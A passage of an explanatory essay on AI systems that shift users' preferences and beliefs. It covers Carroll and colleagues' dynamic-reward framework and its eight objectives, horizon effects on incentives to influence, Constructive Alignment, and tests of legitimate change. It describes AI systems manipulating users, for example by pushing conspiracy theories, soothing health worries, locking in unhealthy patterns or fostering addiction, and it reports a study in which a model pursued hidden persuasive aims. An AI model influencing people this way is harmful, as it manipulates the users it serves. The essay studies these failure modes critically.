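|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |

These correlations mean that the predictions account for roughly 14 to 21 percent of the variation in how much people changed. The predictions did much better than existing tools for detecting manipulation, most of which had no significant correlation with the size of the change. But people's ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, so assuming that nobody changed would have given about the same average error as three of the four models, and only a slightly larger error than GPT-4o.

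GPT-4o underestimated the average change by 1.3 points and Llama overestimated it by 2.8. Adding people's demographics and personality scores noticeably helped only DeepSeek. All four models did worst when GPT-4o had a beneficial aim and personal information about the user, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34.

These are no longer leading models, and the researchers didn't train them for the task, so better forecasts are probably possible. But the study measured beliefs only right after a conversation, and a planner with a long horizon would need to know how they change over weeks. The simplest baseline assumes that beliefs stay as they are. It needs no forecast, but it becomes less realistic as the horizon grows.

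Better forecasts would also require data on people whose beliefs an AI has tried to change. Shen and colleagues tried to limit the risk to participants by telling them about the hidden aims afterward and avoiding high-stakes subjects. A model trained on such data would have little evidence about high-stakes conversations, where a wrong forecast could do the most harm.

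## Eight answers to the question of which self should judge

An AI that plans as if people can't change will still change them, and it can't judge whether a change was for the better. Another proposal is to include the changes in the model and then decide which self's judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues develop this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their first example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrules the present Alice for the sake of the earlier one. But an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy once she stops worrying.

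### A person whose ratings can change

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has one reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a family of them, one for each cognitive state θ the person could be in. When the AI takes an action a in situation s, it can change both the situation and the person:

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

The reward R_θ(s, a) is the rating that the person would give the action if they were in state θ. Any version of the person can therefore rate any step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. Bob, for example, originally rates being left alone at 10 and exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Once converted, he rates them at −100 and 100. If each step is scored using Bob's state at that step, exposure scores higher than leaving him alone over three steps but not over two. The original Bob would reject exposure over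 any number of steps, while the converted Bob would always want it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In that case, identifying the best policy requires first choosing a judge.

They assume that the AI already knows all of these reward functions and how its actions affect them, so any remaining difficulty does not come from a lack of data about people.

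### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. Existing methods resemble six of them, although their designers seldom had changing preferences in mind.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Similar existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that moment | Recommenders trained for long-term engagement |
| Final | The person at the end | RLHF, if each word of a reply is a step |
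| Initial | The person at the start | Current-reward optimization; learning a reward model once and using it for long conversations |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have been by then without the AI | The penalty on unnatural shifts in taste; path-specific objectives with a default policy |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | None |
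| Myopic | The person at that moment, one step at a time | Recommenders trained on the next click; RLHF, if each reply is a step |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Methods that correct for people's biases |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | None |

RLHF appears twice because its classification depends on whether a step is a single word or a whole reply. Each word of a reply can help win over the rater who will judge all of it, but training usually scores each reply separately.

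### Asking the person at the time, or afterwards

The real-time objective is appealing because the person living through each moment is the one who rates it. But it exposes Bob to conspiracy theories, and it can override a preference that every version of the person shares. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, someone rates being left alone at 5 and an intervention at 0. The intervention moves them to a state where they rate being left alone at 25 and another intervention at 20. In both states, they prefer being left alone by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while intervening twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the real-time objective favors intervening. That choice makes sense only if a point means the same thing in both states and if raising someone's ratings is worth going against their consistent wishes.

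The final objective assumes that people judge better in hindsight. That is often true, but the AI can choose which later self will judge. Even with a single step, exposing Bob scores 100 according to the person he becomes, while leaving him alone scores 10. Earlier objections don't count, so the final objective gives the AI even more freedom to influence people than the real-time one.

### Asking the person as they were

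Letting the initial Bob score every step protects him, but it would also keep a conspiracy theorist from changing his mind. If Bob starts out converted, the best policy keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories and converts him again if he happens to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot could similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that a user initially endorses, even if the user would later have questioned them. Periodically relearning the reward model may not help, because a locked-in user will ask for more of the same.

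Lock-in can also mean keeping people from trying things. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked in which a player starts out caring only about delivering plates but comes to like onions by handling them. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the way to the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score.

An AI scored by the initial person can still have a reason to change that person, as in the example of the reluctant poet, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy, and he won't pursue it without encouragement, which his AI assistant can provide. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10, but the assistant keeps him a poet because his initial self would have rated those steps highly.

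Every optimal policy turns Derek into someone who dislikes poetry, so the objective creates an influence incentive under the inaction test. Under the path test, there is no incentive to change what he likes, because his later opinion doesn't affect the score. His unhappiness is a side effect of giving him what he wanted, and only the example's numbers limit how severe and long-lasting it can be.

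Natural-shift scoring relaxes the lock-in. A converted Bob would recover if the system left him alone, so his recovered self soon takes over the scoring and the exposure stops. But this objective can't reward an AI for helping someone develop further than they would have alone. It also doesn't help Derek. He would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so his natural and initial selves give the same scores.

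The privileged objective leaves the choice of judge to the designers. They could choose an ideal version of the person, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can put a user into that state and ask. Inferring the answer from ordinary behavior requires assumptions about which parts of the behavior are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't supply those assumptions. A judge whom designers can consult may still be a bad choice, as the young Derek would be.

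### Forbidding influence, or requiring every self to agree

The constrained objective maximizes real-time reward but allows only policies under which the person develops exactly as they would have without the AI:

P(sequence of cognitive states | policy) = P(sequence of cognitive states | inaction)

This rules out helpful influence as well as harmful influence. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

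Their other new proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence that every self approves of. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

expected total by R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total by R_θ under inaction

for every cognitive state θ the person could reach. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

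For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI could persuade Taylor to choose either career, after which Taylor would prefer that one. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all think staying undecided is worst. Under ParetoUD, the AI should therefore encourage one of the careers, though ParetoUD doesn't determine which. ParetoUD also doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's.

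ParetoUD leaves both Bob and Derek alone, which seems right, but it is cautious because any self can block a policy that the others want, even a self who will never exist. Suppose Bob would like a link to a fact-checking site. The conspiracy theorist he could become would hate it, so ParetoUD rules it out, even if the AI has no plans to turn him into one. A more persuasive AI could turn Bob into more kinds of people, and it would have to satisfy all of them.

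### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers disagree about whether short horizons prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing three effects of a longer horizon.

First, it makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that counts fewer than N steps can't learn a tactic that takes N steps to carry out.

It can also give influence time to pay off. Over H steps, exposing Bob earns 100(H − 1) − 100 and leaving him alone earns 10H, so exposure wins once H is above 2.2. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a finite world with two cognitive states, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. Suppose that, for some positive ε,

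(average reward per step after the change) − (best average reward per step without it) > ε

Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the person. In the proof, changing the person takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost in doing so is fixed too. The benefit keeps growing with the horizon and eventually exceeds any fixed loss.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because planning over a longer horizon can take into account later harm that a short horizon leaves out. In an invented version of the paper's clickbait example, a trusting user gives 3 points for clickbait and 2 for ordinary news, but after one piece of clickbait they stop trusting the site and give 0 for everything. A myopic recommender chooses clickbait because 3 is more than 2. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 points in total, while showing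 only news earns 20. The best plan shows news nine times and then clickbait, earning 21. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait could make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes longer. There may be no safe direction to adjust it. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not optimal with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and no longer optimal with sixteen or more.

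It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender may pick one video at a time, yet pick the one it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Engineers then retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions. Each round of retraining works like a round of reinforcement learning. It estimates the long-term value of each choice under the current policy, then shifts the policy toward the best choices. With accurate predictions and a stable audience, this process would converge on the best long-horizon policy. Real platforms don't fully meet either condition, so it is unknown how far they move toward that policy.

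### Why no objective can tell Bob from Diana

The next table compares what the objectives recommend for Bob, Derek, the clickbait reader and Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. It assumes that Bob starts out unconverted, Diana starts out tired, and there are at least three steps. The table omits the privileged objective because its results depend on the chosen judge.

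| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Expose | Leave alone | News until the last step | Nudge |
| Final | Expose | Encourage until the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
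| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Every objective that nudges Diana also exposes Bob, because the two cases have the same numbers and differ only in what the actions and states are called. Suppose an AI might be dealing with either of them, and it should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Any formula that uses only the ratings and how they change will get one of the two wrong. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right behavior may not be identifiable from the mathematical structure, even if there is a right answer.

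One could resist this argument by denying that the verdicts differ. When Diana is tired, she says she wants to be left alone, and perhaps an AI should respect that. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD would then get all four cases right. The argument depends on the intuition that nudging her is acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues warn that nudging her may be paternalistic.

A stronger objection is that the model leaves out facts that matter, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is good for Diana. If the ratings reflected these facts, the two cases would no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could get everything relevant from people's ratings. The argument therefore rules out only solutions that get all their information from what people would say they want.

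### Can better numbers settle it?

Each version of Bob can change the outcome by adjusting his ratings. If the original Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he arguably should rate the first exposure much lower than −100. To prevent exposure over three steps, he would have to rate it below −170. At −171, exposure earns −171 + 100 + 100 = 29, just less than the 30 for leaving him alone. But the converted Bob could then raise his own rating from 100 to 101, bringing the total to 31. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that neither side ever has a reason to stop.

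Another possibility is to weight the selves. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such decisions take a weighted average of what their different selves value. With a weight of w on the original Bob and 1 − w on the converted one, the value per step is

always expose: −100w + 100(1 − w)

never expose: 10w − 100(1 − w)

Leaving Bob alone scores higher only if w is above about 0.65, so equal weights would favor exposing him. Diana's threshold is the same, so anyone who wanted to protect him and still nudge her would have to weight the two cases differently, for reasons that aren't in the numbers. Carroll and colleagues add that a planner that chose new weights at each step might keep abandoning its own plans.

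A designer could also treat the person's cognitive state as part of the situation and use a single reward function that depends on it. This still requires choosing which self should judge. On the most natural reading, the current self scores each step, which makes this the same as the real-time objective.

### Limits on how an AI may change someone

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will shape people's preferences and tries to restrict how they do it. The AI pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five limits:

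- **Inner coherence:** it must not create too much conflict between the person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person at the end must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** their preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would be under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI must not be expected to increase factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences.
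- **Empowerment:** the less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The first limit wouldn't help if Bob came to believe in the conspiracies wholeheartedly. The second has the same weakness as the final objective, since the converted Bob endorses his conversion. Bounded influence can't distinguish Bob from Diana if it measures preferences by ratings, because their ratings change by the same amount.

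The formula for bounded influence also misses changes that cancel out on average, because it compares the person's average preferences under the AI with their average preferences under the baseline. If the AI were equally likely to push someone to the left or to the right, the average would stay in the middle and the measured influence would be zero. This would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares whole distributions.

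Epistemic integrity does separate the two cases, because it forbids filling Bob's head with falsehoods but allows a truthful nudge for Diana. It can do this because it depends on which beliefs are true, a standard outside their ratings. That is an improvement on the eight objectives, but the rule covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements, so it would not stop an AI from changing someone's politics or religion without telling them anything false. Someone also has to decide what the evidence supports.

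*Constructive Alignment* criticizes ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, but the strength of the limits it proposes depends on the baseline, tolerances and preference measure that designers choose. A baseline of no intervention can also protect an addiction or a habit of violence. The paper acknowledges that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

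### Legitimate and illegitimate change

People may also have views about how they want their preferences to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for research on these views and on what distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. A DR-MDP can represent such views only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate the move from one state to another. Diana would differ from Bob if, when tired, she disliked each nudge but still wanted to become someone who exercises. If an AI can change these views too, the question of which self should judge returns, because a thoroughly converted Bob would probably be glad that someone had converted him.

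The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. That rule covers both failures in Bob's case, converting him and keeping him converted, but it leaves open what makes a change legitimate.

One answer is to judge the change by whether the person chose the process and could have slowed it down or stopped it, rather than by the result. Diana's change passes this test if she signed up for the trainer and can switch it off, but Bob's fails if the system started showing him the videos unasked. The test is less clear for someone who chose to use a recommender without expecting it to change their tastes, and who could leave at any time but no longer wants to.

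Philosophers who write about nudges have proposed judging them by the verdict of the person nudged. Carroll and colleagues describe a test by Paul and Sunstein, under which a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and requires people to approve both before and after. Bob's and Diana's cases both pass the first test and fail the second. ParetoUD extends the second test from single nudges to whole policies and is similarly cautious.

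These tests also assume that a change of mind is more than noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions, with six pairs repeated twice in every session. Even with no AI trying to persuade them, they gave an answer different from their usual one to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

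Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but it can't tell which is which from choices alone. Someone who considers fewer facts in the last session may have worked out what matters, or may just want to finish. An AI whose objective is to defer to the final self would treat both the same way.

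Conversations give more evidence about why someone changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a written rubric to look for harmful influence in real chatbot conversations, including cases where a chatbot distorted a user's values. The rubric separates distortion from genuine development by signs such as a user later saying that the AI talked them into a moral position. Regret about an action counts only if the user connects it to the AI's influence. This guards against blaming a chatbot for every change in a user's values, but it means the rubric will miss users who, like the converted Bob, are still content with what the chatbot persuaded them to believe.
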